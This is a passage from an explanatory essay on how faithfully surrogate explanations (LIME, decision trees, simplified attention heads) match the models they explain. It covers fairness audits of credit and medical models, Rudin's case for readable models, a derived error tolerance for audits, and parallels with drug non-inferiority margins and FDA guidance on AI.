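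The errors in the tree's parity gap are all well below the d/p bound. Whether they are small enough depends on the size of the gap being audited. An error of 0.5 points hardly matters when the network's gap is 16.1 points. In the intensive care data, the error was almost as large as the gap, so a tree could make a small disparity nearly disappear or look almost twice as large.

The worst-served group is usually a minority, but not always. On the income data, LIME matched the network 20.6 points less often for one sex than for the other, yet the rate for the worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below the overall rate. Both figures can be right only if that sex made up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means the men. Because they were the majority, they pulled the overall rate towards their own, which made their shortfall look modest.

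Agreement can also look similar across groups because the model makes the same decision in most cases. The logistic regression for intensive care predicted survival for 96% of patients, and the tree's agreement rates for men and women differed by 1.2 points. Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how reliably the tree ranked patients the model predicted would die above those it predicted would survive, and here the gap between men and women was 8.1 points.

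### When unequal fidelity distorts an audit

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how errors in each group affect the parity gap. Write the surrogate's output for each person as the model's output plus an error, which is positive if the surrogate's output is too high and negative if it is too low. Average this over each group and subtract one average from the other. The model's outputs give the model's own gap, and the errors give the rest:

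surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error in group 1 − average error in group 0

The d/p bound follows from this, because the average error in a group can't be larger than its disagreement rate.

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals count in opposite directions in this formula, so equal agreement rates don't guarantee a correct gap. If a tree matches the model on 95% of each group, but wrongly approves 5% of one group and wrongly refuses 5% of the other, its gap will be off by 10 points. A tree that matches the model on 99% of one group and only 80% of the other can still get the gap exactly right if its wrong approvals and wrong refusals balance within each group.

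LIME's results on the income data come close to the second case. Despite the 20.6-point difference in agreement, the gap between the sexes in average predicted probability was off by only 0.8 points, though the gap in yes-or-no decisions may have been further off. Unequal agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but an auditor who cares about parity should compare the groups' average signed errors. Unequal agreement matters more to someone explaining individual decisions, because a wrong explanation of one applicant's refusal doesn't help that applicant, even if a wrong explanation of someone else's approval cancels it out in the average.

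To estimate the effect on decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees the model's prediction and an explanation of it. They held average fidelity at 85% and varied how far fidelity for one sex fell below that average, from 0 to 15 points. The officer's accuracy differed more between male and female applicants as the shortfall grew. They estimate that unequal fidelity alone could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

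That is about one applicant in 300, and the estimate depends on strong assumptions. No real officers took part, and the simulated officer's chances of deciding correctly came from an earlier study of people doing a different task. The simulation makes it plausible that unequal fidelity harms decisions, but I wouldn't put much weight on the figure of 200.

 The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

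### Why the gaps arise and what narrows them

The evidence is weak that surrogates do badly on small groups because they have too few examples to learn from. When Balagopalan and colleagues rebuilt their trees using equal numbers from each group, the gaps didn't reliably narrow, and the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive care data widened substantially.

They had more success with a version of LIME that fits the explanation, then refits it with extra weight on the cases it got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points often remained. It made no difference on the defendants' records.

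Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and changing one property of the data at a time. They then compared LIME's agreement with a model in each group. The largest differences they produced with neural networks were:

- 1.6 points when they varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data between 5% and 50%
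- 1.6 points when they hid a relevant input from the model
- 4.5 points when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range on one input
- 27.6 points when the same input predicted different outcomes in the two groups

The last of these, which statisticians call concept shift, would arise if, for example, long working hours predicted a high income for men but not for women. When Mhasawade and colleagues increased concept shift from moderate to high, the difference in agreement rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points for one network and from 1.5 to 5.9 for another. Only one of the two networks received group membership as an input. For logistic regression, the difference never exceeded 0.6 points.

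The 27.6 figure comes from an extreme artificial setting, but the pattern fits the real income data, where the link between hours and income differed by sex. Even with equal numbers of men and women in the training data, LIME's agreement differed between them by 4.6 to 7.8 points. A lender may therefore not be able to even out fidelity by collecting more records from the smaller group. Where the model treats the groups differently, the surrogate needs enough detail to reproduce the difference.

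The problem also occurs outside tables of personal data. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compares pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", and reports that the faithfulness of explanations of language models differed by gender.

Fidelity within a small group is also harder to measure. A random sample of 400 loan applications would include only about 80 from a group with a 20% share. If the true agreement rate is 95%, the typical sampling error is about 1.1 points for the whole sample but 2.4 points for that group. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) points out that the largest gap among several groups is especially sensitive to the smallest ones. (It compares explanations with human reasons instead of with the model, but the statistics are the same.)

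*Beyond the Mean* (2026) tests a language model that imitates survey respondents. This task differs from explaining a model, but an average score can hide a fault in the same way. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the imitation scored 0.85 overall and 0.40 among conservatives. The lower score may reflect a serious failure, but it is hard to interpret because the subgroups were small. The paper calls its subgroup gaps only "suggestive" for this reason.

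### When the inputs change

A fidelity figure also depends on which inputs the tester used. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, considered an auditor who can query a model but doesn't know what population it serves. Their example model predicted whether people in California earned more than $50,000, and its true parity gap between the sexes was 0.01. When they queried it with data on people from other US states, the estimated gap was off by 0.13 on average. With a limit of 0.2, data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have led the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model exceeded it.

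These errors occurred even though the model itself answered every query. A surrogate that matched it perfectly would have given the same wrong answers, so the auditor of the credit model needs both a faithful tree and applications that resemble the lender's real ones.

An explanation can also stop matching its model on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small language models to complete strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the model had to choose the closing bracket that matched an earlier opening one.

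Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head that finds the matching bracket. The head compares positions in the string using lists of 32 numbers, and the researchers kept only the few directions in which those lists varied most. With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. A reviewer who relied on the simplified model would have expected failures that the original didn't have.

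Another simplification, which made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely until the brackets were nested more deeply than any in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so a reviewer relying on the simplified model would have trusted the original a little too much.

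Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models that they trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, looking only at characters the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on languages the model had never seen. It was lowest when they simplified a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the code. For that head, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language.

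The drop was much smaller for spaces and standard Java keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby characters, so an average over all characters would understate the damage to copying. Another change of input, Java code nested more deeply than the training examples, produced no clear drop.

One possible cause is that the researchers used familiar inputs to choose which directions to keep, so adding unfamiliar inputs might help. But a direction can account for little of the variance and still be essential for new cases, much as a fault in 10% of loan applications contributes little to the variance. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger discrepancies.

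Later work has tried to measure the problem more carefully and reduce it. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test in which researchers moved a small network's inputs steadily away from the familiar ones. The mismatch between the network and a fixed explanation grew with every step, while an explanation that adapted to the new inputs kept the mismatch near zero. This is encouraging, but the researchers controlled the shift in their toy network, and a reviewer may not know that a shift has happened.

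*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. It compares that circuit with one found directly on the new version, using 200 test prompts for each. It also estimates how much the score would vary between samples of prompts, so a reader can tell a real failure from noise. A circuit found on the first version may work on the second even if a circuit found on the second fails on the first.

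*Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to make circuits more stable by leaving out components that are sensitive to changes in the data. When the researchers searched for circuits again on altered sets of images, the certified circuits usually overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did. The exception was a set of anomalous images, on which both kinds varied widely. Overlap shows that the method finds the same components again, but it doesn't establish that those components reproduce the model's behaviour.

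*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scientific theory of AI deserves more confidence when its predictions hold on data researchers haven't yet seen. For the credit model, that could mean testing the tree on applications from a new region or from a recession before relying on it for such cases.

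## Whether an approximate explanation is acceptable at all

A surrogate that agrees with its model on 95% of cases can still get an audited gap badly wrong, and it may match less well on new inputs. One response is to stop resting important decisions on approximate explanations. The best-known argument for this is Cynthia Rudin's, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It runs roughly as follows:

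1. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation that doesn't match everywhere is wrong somewhere.
3. The reviewer can't tell where, and so can't trust either the explanation or the model.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, somebody could build a readable model that is just as accurate.
5. Those decisions should therefore use the readable model.

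The opening step is nearly right, because if an exact surrogate is short enough to read, the lender may as well use it instead of the model. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "The model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000" may be true of every such applicant without describing how the model treats anyone else. Rudin later co-wrote the work on lenders' explanations in which rules of this kind had no exceptions on three credit datasets.

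### Errors that don't matter, and errors a reviewer can find

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them. Her argument is fair for a rejected applicant, who gets one explanation and can't tell whether it is wrong.

An auditor usually wants to know something about the whole population, and some errors can't change the answer. Suppose the lender's limit is a gap of 10 points and the smaller group makes up 20% of applicants. If the tree shows a gap of 3 points and disagrees with the model on 1% of applicants, its gap is off by at most 5 points, so the model's gap is at most 8 points, whichever applicants they disagree on. Rudin's distrust would be justified at her 90% agreement, because the error could then reach 50 points.

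Reviewers can also find many of the errors by running the model on a case and checking whether the surrogate gives the same output. In the credit example, an auditor can rule out the 25-point error by running the model on all 2,000 members of the smaller group, which gives that group's exact approval rate. Any remaining errors are among the other 8,000 applicants, where even 500 errors can move the gap by only 6.25 points. Reviewers can't see errors on inputs that nobody has run, but they can estimate roughly how common those errors are from a random sample.

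Rudin also objects that a surrogate can make the same predictions as a model from different inputs, and querying doesn't solve this problem. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate that used race could still match such a model closely. Rudin thinks this happened in the dispute over the COMPAS risk score. The problem doesn't matter to an auditor comparing approval rates, who needs only the decisions, but a surrogate can't establish whether the model uses race, however closely their predictions match.

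*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that approximate explanations can still be worth having. People rely on human experts' accounts of their own judgments, even though these are often inaccurate too. The paper cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. It acknowledges other studies in which explanations made people rely on a system too much, or worsened the decisions people and the system made together.

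The radiology result supports giving radiologists heatmaps, but it is much weaker support for a regulator approving the system based on those heatmaps. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and overrule the system on a particular patient, while the regulator makes one decision that covers every future patient.

### Whether a readable model would do as well

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as incomes and past offences. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Models that people could read directly performed as well as the black boxes. On records from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms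 differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

She also gives a reason to expect such results. Many quite different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call these near-best models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a readable model. She is right to say only "probably", because on the insurance data described earlier, the neural network clearly beat a linear model trained on the same costs, though a more flexible readable model might have closed the gap. Rudin also accepts that finding the readable model can take a lot of computation and expertise.

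An auditor also has to work with a model that already exists. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that people can only explain older or inaccessible systems after the fact. Perhaps the lender should have built a simpler model, but the auditor still has to decide whether the one in use breaks the rules.

For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning any black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This rule would suit a release review well. If a lender's readable model is 0.2 points less accurate than its black box, the lender will struggle to justify a model that needs a surrogate. If a hospital's readable model would miss many more strokes than its black box, an approximate explanation of the black box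 is worth considering.

### A language model designed to be readable

Developers of large language models have had no readable model of similar ability to use instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build one. The model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion weights. Just before it produces each word, an extra layer rewrites its internal state as a sum of "concepts", plus a leftover term for whatever the concepts miss. More than 33,000 of the concepts are named, and represent things like a topic or a style of writing. About three times as many are unnamed concepts that the model learned itself. Each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the leftover term, so a reader can see how much any concept raised or lowered it.

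Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness with an explicit tolerance, ξ. They first specify a set of interventions, such as hiding a word of the input or turning a concept down. An attribution is faithful if, for each intervention in the set,

|actual change in the score − change the attribution implies| ≤ ξ

If an attribution implies that turning down a concept will lower a word's score by 2.0 and the score actually falls by 1.9, the attribution passes at ξ = 0.1 and fails at ξ = 0.05. This definition requires every intervention to pass, whereas the infidelity score is an average and can hide a few large errors among many small ones. The interventions must also resemble changes that occurred in the model's training, which addresses the concern that a model's response to unrealistic inputs means little.

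A model counts as "inherently interpretable" only if it also computes its output through the concepts, the concepts' names describe them accurately, and the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction. Madsen and colleagues stress that this guarantee covers particular questions and doesn't make every part of the network understandable.

For the concept layer, ξ is zero by design, but this covers only the last step, from concepts to words. How the rest of the network gets from the text to those concepts is about as hard to interpret as in any other language model. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 88% to 89% of the size of the final scores, and this figure doesn't separate out the share from named concepts. The team could have raised it to 100% by removing the leftover term, but doing so weakened the model too much.

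The main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. The model then averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for LLaMA3 8B.

The rival models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these comparisons can't isolate how much readability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. They found a small performance loss that didn't grow with scale, which is good evidence that the loss is tolerable. But the models that beat Steerling-8B are also small and well behind the 2026 frontier, so a reviewer of a frontier model can't yet ask for a readable equivalent.

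### A surrogate that fits every observation so far

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard between Rudin's demand for a readable model and the usual acceptance of some error. The standard draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a scientific theory means believing that it fits what people can observe, without believing what it claims about the unobservable. A surrogate must likewise reproduce every recorded output of the model, but this does not guarantee that it is accurate on untried cases. When a new case contradicts the surrogate, its maintainer must revise it by a documented procedure until it fits every recorded case again.

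They demonstrate this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. Each rule in the surrogate gives ranges for up to three measurements. The surrogate was tested on 4,177 abalone one at a time and was revised after 187 of them (4.5%). The final 20 rules gave the same answer as the network for all 4,177.

If the credit tree met this standard on all 10,000 applications, its parity gap for those applicants would equal the model's, as would any other figure that depends only on the decisions. But an auditor who had all 10,000 decisions could compute these figures without the tree, so the tree would add only a short description of what the model did.

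The auditor can't conclude that the tree will be right about the next applicant, because a plain list of the 10,000 applicants and their outcomes would also fit every observation without predicting any new outcome. Twenty rules for 4,177 cases leave much less room for memorising, so they probably capture a real pattern, but they would not reveal a fault that affects a kind of applicant nobody has yet submitted.

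The record of revisions is more informative about new cases. Each case tests the surrogate before the surrogate adapts to it, so the share of recent cases that forced a revision is a rough guide to how the surrogate will do on similar cases. The 4.5% is too crude for this because it includes the early cases, when there were hardly any rules, and doesn't separate abalone that no rule covered from those that a rule got wrong.

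A perfect fit also doesn't show which inputs the model relies on. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can fit all the observations while following different logic. They narrow the choice by making each rule use the measurements that LIME scores highest for that case. This helps only to the extent that LIME's scores are right. LIME also needs the model's outputs on 5,000 altered copies of a case before anyone knows which rules apply, and an auditor who can get those outputs could run the model on the case itself. If the lender retrains the model, the old observations no longer describe it and the surrogate has to be rebuilt.

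### Explanations as evidence and as leads

How much error is acceptable depends heavily on what the reviewer does after reading the explanation. If an auditor reads the parity gap off the tree and clears the lender on that basis, the auditor is using the tree as evidence. Any error in the tree then directly affects the decision, so the auditor needs a limit on how much error to accept.

The auditor could instead use the tree to decide what to test in the model. If the tree splits applicants by postcode, for example, the auditor can take 200 applications, change only the postcode, and check whether any of the model's decisions change. If they do, the auditor has direct evidence that postcode affects the model's decisions, and this evidence doesn't depend on how closely the tree matches the model.

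A fairly bad explanation can be useful in this way. Suppose an explanation makes 40 claims about the credit model, and ten are true. If testing each claim takes 200 queries, the auditor wastes 6,000 queries on the false ones but still ends up with ten confirmed findings. The same explanation would be useless as evidence, because three quarters of its claims are false.

Faults that the explanation never mentions are a more serious problem, because checking its claims won't reveal them. An auditor can therefore block a model if a fault the explanation suggests is confirmed, but shouldn't approve a model merely because no suggested fault was confirmed. To approve it, the auditor also needs some idea of how many faults this kind of review misses.

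The checks must also be able to tell competing explanations apart. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's inner workings should count as evaluation only if they can be refuted by tests, reproduced on other inputs and used to predict new behaviour. They imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine forms in Spanish. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the neuron may be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's stated gender, which would be harmless. More sentences of the same kind would fit both explanations, so the reviewer needs different ones, such as sentences about women who are doctors.

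Whether an approximate explanation is acceptable also depends on who supplied it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts developers debugging their own model with a bank explaining a refusal that the customer may challenge. The developers want the most informative explanation they can get, while the bank can pick a convenient one from many defensible explanations, and the customer will struggle to detect this. An auditor can catch a supplier's false claims by testing them on the model, but the supplier can still steer the explanation away from a real fault. When the supplier has something to lose, the auditor should build the explanation from their own queries to the model.

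### When to measure the model directly

Bordt and colleagues also argue that when an examiner can properly test an explanation, the explanation is usually redundant, and testing the model's decisions directly is better. They are largely right about quantities the auditor can name in advance, such as the parity gap. With 500 random queries in each group and approval rates of 60% and 52%, the auditor can estimate the gap to within about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The tree's gap could be off by 25 percentage points, so relying on the tree alone could lead to a much larger error.

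A surrogate can still help if the auditor uses it alongside the queries. The auditor first computes the tree's gap between the groups over all 10,000 applications, then uses the same 1,000 queries to estimate the tree's average signed error in each group, and subtracts the difference between those errors from the gap. If the tree disagrees with the model on 5% of each group, the margin of error shrinks from about 6 points to about 3, because the tree's errors vary less from applicant to applicant than the decisions do. The tree can be biased, since the auditor uses the queries to measure the bias and remove it.

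Direct measurement can't replace an explanation when the reviewer doesn't know what to measure. A hospital deciding whether to release a model may worry about faults that nobody has anticipated, and an explanation can suggest where to look for them. The law may also require reasons, as it does for US credit denials, and approval rates don't provide them. If the supplier allows no queries and releases no decisions, the auditor can't measure the gap or check the surrogate, and has to rely on the supplier's own fidelity figure.

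## Deriving the tolerance from the decision

An auditor who has only the credit tree needs to know how often it can disagree with the model before the tree's parity gap stops being useful. The answer depends on how close that gap is to the limit and how far each disagreement can move the gap. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on explaining models lacks shared criteria for judging explanations by the decisions they support. When a decision depends on a single number, simple arithmetic can supply such a criterion.

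### A rule for decisions that turn on one number

The auditor can work out the tolerance in five steps:

1. Name the audited quantity and its limit, which may come from a law, a contract or the lender's own policy.
2. Read the quantity's value off the surrogate.
3. Find the error multiplier, k. For the parity gap, k is 1 divided by the smaller group's share of applicants, as worked out earlier.
4. Set an allowance for sampling error, because the applications examined may be unrepresentative by chance.
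5. Subtract the value and the allowance from the limit, and divide by k:

tolerance = (limit − value − sampling error) / k

Suppose the lender's policy allows a gap of at most 0.10, or ten percentage points. The tree approves 60% of the larger group and 56% of the smaller one, so its gap is 0.04. The auditor allows 0.01 for sampling error. The smaller group makes up 20% of applicants, so k is 5. The tolerance is (0.10 − 0.04 − 0.01) / 5 = 0.01, or 1% of applications. The tree disagrees with the model on 5% of applications, so it fails.

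At 5% disagreement, the model's gap could be as large as 0.30 or as small as zero, so the auditor can't tell whether the lender has broken its policy.

With the same limit and the same sampling allowance, the tolerance changes as follows:

| Gap shown by the tree | Smaller group is 50% of applicants (k = 2) | 20% (k = 5) | 5% (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| 0.04 | 2.5% | 1% | 0.25% |
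| 0.08 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tree's gap is 0.09, the sampling allowance uses up all the remaining distance to the limit, so no disagreement is tolerable.

The 95% tree fails everywhere in this table, but it may be good enough for a different decision. Suppose the lender has promised to approve at least half of all applicants, and the tree approves 59.2%. Each disagreement moves the overall approval rate by one applicant in 10,000, so k is 1. The limit is now a minimum, so the auditor subtracts it from the tree's approval rate, which gives a tolerance of (0.592 − 0.50 − 0.01) / 1 = 8.2%. The tree's 5% disagreement is within that tolerance.

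The right sampling allowance depends on whom the conclusion is about. If the auditor runs the tree on all 10,000 applications and draws conclusions only about those, there is no sampling error, and the tolerance for the parity gap rises from 1% to 1.2%. If the conclusion also covers future applicants of the same kind, the auditor needs an allowance of about 0.02 to be 95% confident that the true gap is no larger than the measured gap plus the allowance, and the tolerance falls to 0.8%.

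A tree that would otherwise fail can pass if its disagreement with the model is measured separately for each group. The gap can be off by at most the sum of the two disagreement rates, so in this example they can total no more than 5%. A tree that disagrees with the model on 2.5% of each group passes, even though its overall agreement is only 97.5%.

Because the auditor reads the value off the surrogate, a lender might try to cheat by supplying a tree that shows no gap, but this would gain the lender very little. The tolerance for such a tree is 1.8%, and a model that disagrees with it at that rate has a gap of at most 0.09 before sampling error. The tree described earlier, which hid an eight-point gap while agreeing with the model on 98.4% of applications, would pass. But the lender's policy allows an eight-point gap, so the auditor would still reach the right decision. This protection depends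 on an accurate figure for disagreement, which the auditor has to test separately.

A release review can use similar reasoning if the reviewer can name the smallest fault that would change the decision. Suppose a hospital would refuse any stroke model with a fault that adds 1 to the predicted log-odds of death for 5% of patients. The earlier formula for an omitted fault, again assuming a variance of 2, implies that a surrogate with an R-squared above 0.976 can't have left this fault out completely. For a fault affecting 1% of patients, the threshold rises to 0.995. Passing the threshold only guarantees that the surrogate's formula contains some trace of the fault, and the reviewer still has to notice it.

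### Weighing the two possible mistakes

The rule above protects against the worst possible arrangement of disagreements, which may be stricter than the stakes justify. Suppose approving a faulty model loses L and blocking a sound one forgoes a benefit B. If p is the probability that the model is faulty, approving it costs pL on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Approving is the better choice only when

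p < B / (B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the reviewer should approve only when the probability of a fault is below 1%. Only the ratio of L to B matters, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. If the reviewer thinks L is between 50 and 200 times B, the threshold is between about 0.5% and 2%.

To use this threshold, the reviewer needs a probability. Developers often support a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that safety cases generally end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, so the decision-maker doesn't know how likely the claim is to be true. Putting a probability on the claim would also help developers judge when they have done enough safety work.

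Criminal courts have long weighed the two mistakes differently. In *Replies*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2020) discusses Blackstone's ratio, the principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then under the formula a court should convict only when the probability of innocence is below 1/11, or about 9%. Elgin notes that jurors don't apply the ratio themselves, because it has already shaped the rules of evidence. A regulator could likewise fix the ratio of L to B before any particular audit, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a lender.

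Infidelity can push the probability of a fault over the threshold even when the explanation shows the same result. Suppose the tree's gap is 0.04, the limit is 0.10, and past comparisons suggest that the errors of such trees in estimating the model's gap have a standard deviation of 0.02. If these errors are normally distributed around zero, the model has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, so the auditor can approve it at the 1% threshold. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the chance is 2.3%, and the auditor should block the model. This calculation assumes that the lender didn't pick the tree for its small gap. If the lender might have, the worst-case rule is safer.

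The same costs show when a better explanation is worth paying for. Suppose that 10% of the models offered to a hospital have a serious fault, B is $1 million and L is $99 million. The reviewer never raises a false alarm and catches whatever faults the explanation exposes:

| Share of faults the explanation exposes | Probability of a fault after a clean review | Best decision after a clean review | Average gain per model, compared with blocking everything |
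|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | Block | $0 |
| 80% | 2.2% | Block | $0 |
| 95% | 0.55% | Approve | $405,000 |
| 99% | 0.11% | Approve | $801,000 |

Improving the explanation from catching 50% of faults to catching 80% is worth nothing, because the hospital should block every model either way. Going from 80% to 95% is worth up to $405,000 per model, and going from 95% to 99% is worth almost as much. The explanation is useful only if it misses fewer than about 9% of faults. More generally, if p is the probability of a fault before the review, the largest tolerable miss rate is (B / L) × (1 − p) / p.

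Researchers can estimate the miss rate by planting faults in models and counting how many the reviewers miss. An agreement rate or R-squared doesn't measure this.

### Margins in drug trials

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Giving trial patients a placebo may be unethical when an effective treatment exists for a serious illness. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) quotes international guidance (ICH E10) that a placebo is generally inappropriate when an available treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. Researchers can instead compare a new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

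The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole benefit over a placebo, which researchers estimate from earlier trials. If the new drug falls short of the existing one by less than M1, it must have some effect. M2 is usually smaller, because doctors want the new drug to keep a worthwhile part of the benefit.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes an example. In earlier trials, the 95% confidence interval for the existing drug's benefit was 10 to 16 points. The cautious figure, 10, is what the FDA calls M1. A margin of 4 would preserve at least 6 of those 10 points, or 60%. To succeed, the new trial must show that the new drug falls short of the existing one by less than 4 points, even at the unfavourable end of the trial's own confidence interval.

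Much of the EMA's advice would suit auditors too. Researchers should fix the margin in advance, because they will struggle to show later that the results didn't influence a change. They also can't justify a margin clinically just by saying it preserves some fraction of the benefit. If a drug is very effective, losing even a modest fraction of its effect could do serious harm. If no feasible trial is large enough to meet a sensible margin, researchers should say so instead of choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin". Similarly, if no readable tree agrees with the credit model on 99% of applications, that doesn't justify the auditor accepting 95%.

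The choice of M2 is controversial. EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, commented on the FDA's 2010 draft that deciding what fraction to preserve was subjective and often poorly understood. It proposed that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA didn't provide a new definition in the final version. The tolerance rule has a similar weakness, because the arithmetic gives no reason to set the limit on the parity gap at ten points instead of eight. But the auditor can often take the limit from a law or policy that someone else wrote.

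The comparison with drug trials is imperfect in three ways. A trial measures patients' outcomes on the same scale as the margin, while an auditor usually measures disagreements and needs k to convert them into an error in the gap. The trial's test is one-sided because a new drug can be better than the old one, but a surrogate that departs from its model in either direction is wrong about the model, so the EMA's equivalence comparisons, which limit differences in both directions, are a closer match. M1 comes from past placebo trials, and auditors have no comparable evidence on how much an explanation improves their decisions.

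One warning from drug trials does apply to explanations. Two drugs look equally good in a trial where neither works, so similar results are informative only if the trial could have detected a real difference. The FDA and EMA call this ability "assay sensitivity". A surrogate can likewise look faithful because the test cases were easy, for example when the model makes the same decision about nearly everyone.

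### Stricter requirements for riskier uses

Engineers who rely on computer simulations have another way to decide how much checking is enough. ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers simulations of medical devices. The FDA borrowed the standard's main concepts for a draft on AI in drug development, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025).

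The draft asks companies to rate a model's risk from two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two examples:

- A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high.
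- An AI model checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models but doesn't say how much stricter. The cost formula can quantify how other evidence changes the tolerance. In the hospital example, the explanation could miss at most 9% of faults when 10% of models were faulty. If other tests had already lowered the probability of a fault to 2%, the explanation could miss up to 49% of the remaining faults. An explanation that is too inaccurate to rely on alone may be good enough as a second check, as long as it doesn't miss the same faults as the first.

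The FDA's draft is not binding. In mid-2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still described it as a draft. The FDA (2026) and the EMA have also released ten joint principles on using AI to generate evidence about drugs.

ASME wrote its standard for simulations based on physics. An engineer simulating a heart valve can appeal to known physical laws when the simulation goes somewhat beyond the tested conditions, but an auditor using a decision tree fitted to a model's past decisions cannot. However, the auditor only needs to query the model to check the surrogate against it, whereas the engineer may need a laboratory or patients to check a simulation against reality. An auditor with plenty of queries can therefore reasonably demand a much closer match than an engineer could.

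### When an explanation is "true enough"

In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin gives a broader account of why people may rely on representations they know to be inaccurate. She argues that science uses models known to be false, and that scientists expect to replace them with better models, not the literal truth. A review of the book gives the example of astronomers, who may treat planets as points with no size when calculating their motion. The assumption is false but harmless for that purpose, though it would be useless for studying earthquakes.

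Elgin calls these representations "felicitous falsehoods". In her replies to critics, she says they are acceptable because they differ from the truth only in negligible ways or by negligible amounts. What is negligible depends on the purpose, so a falsehood that works in one setting may fail in another. Two falsehoods that work separately can also fail when combined. Physicists may model an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for one problem and as having a rigid shell for another, but combining the two models makes no sense.

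Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, also points out that people call very different things approximations. Each kind has a counterpart among surrogates:

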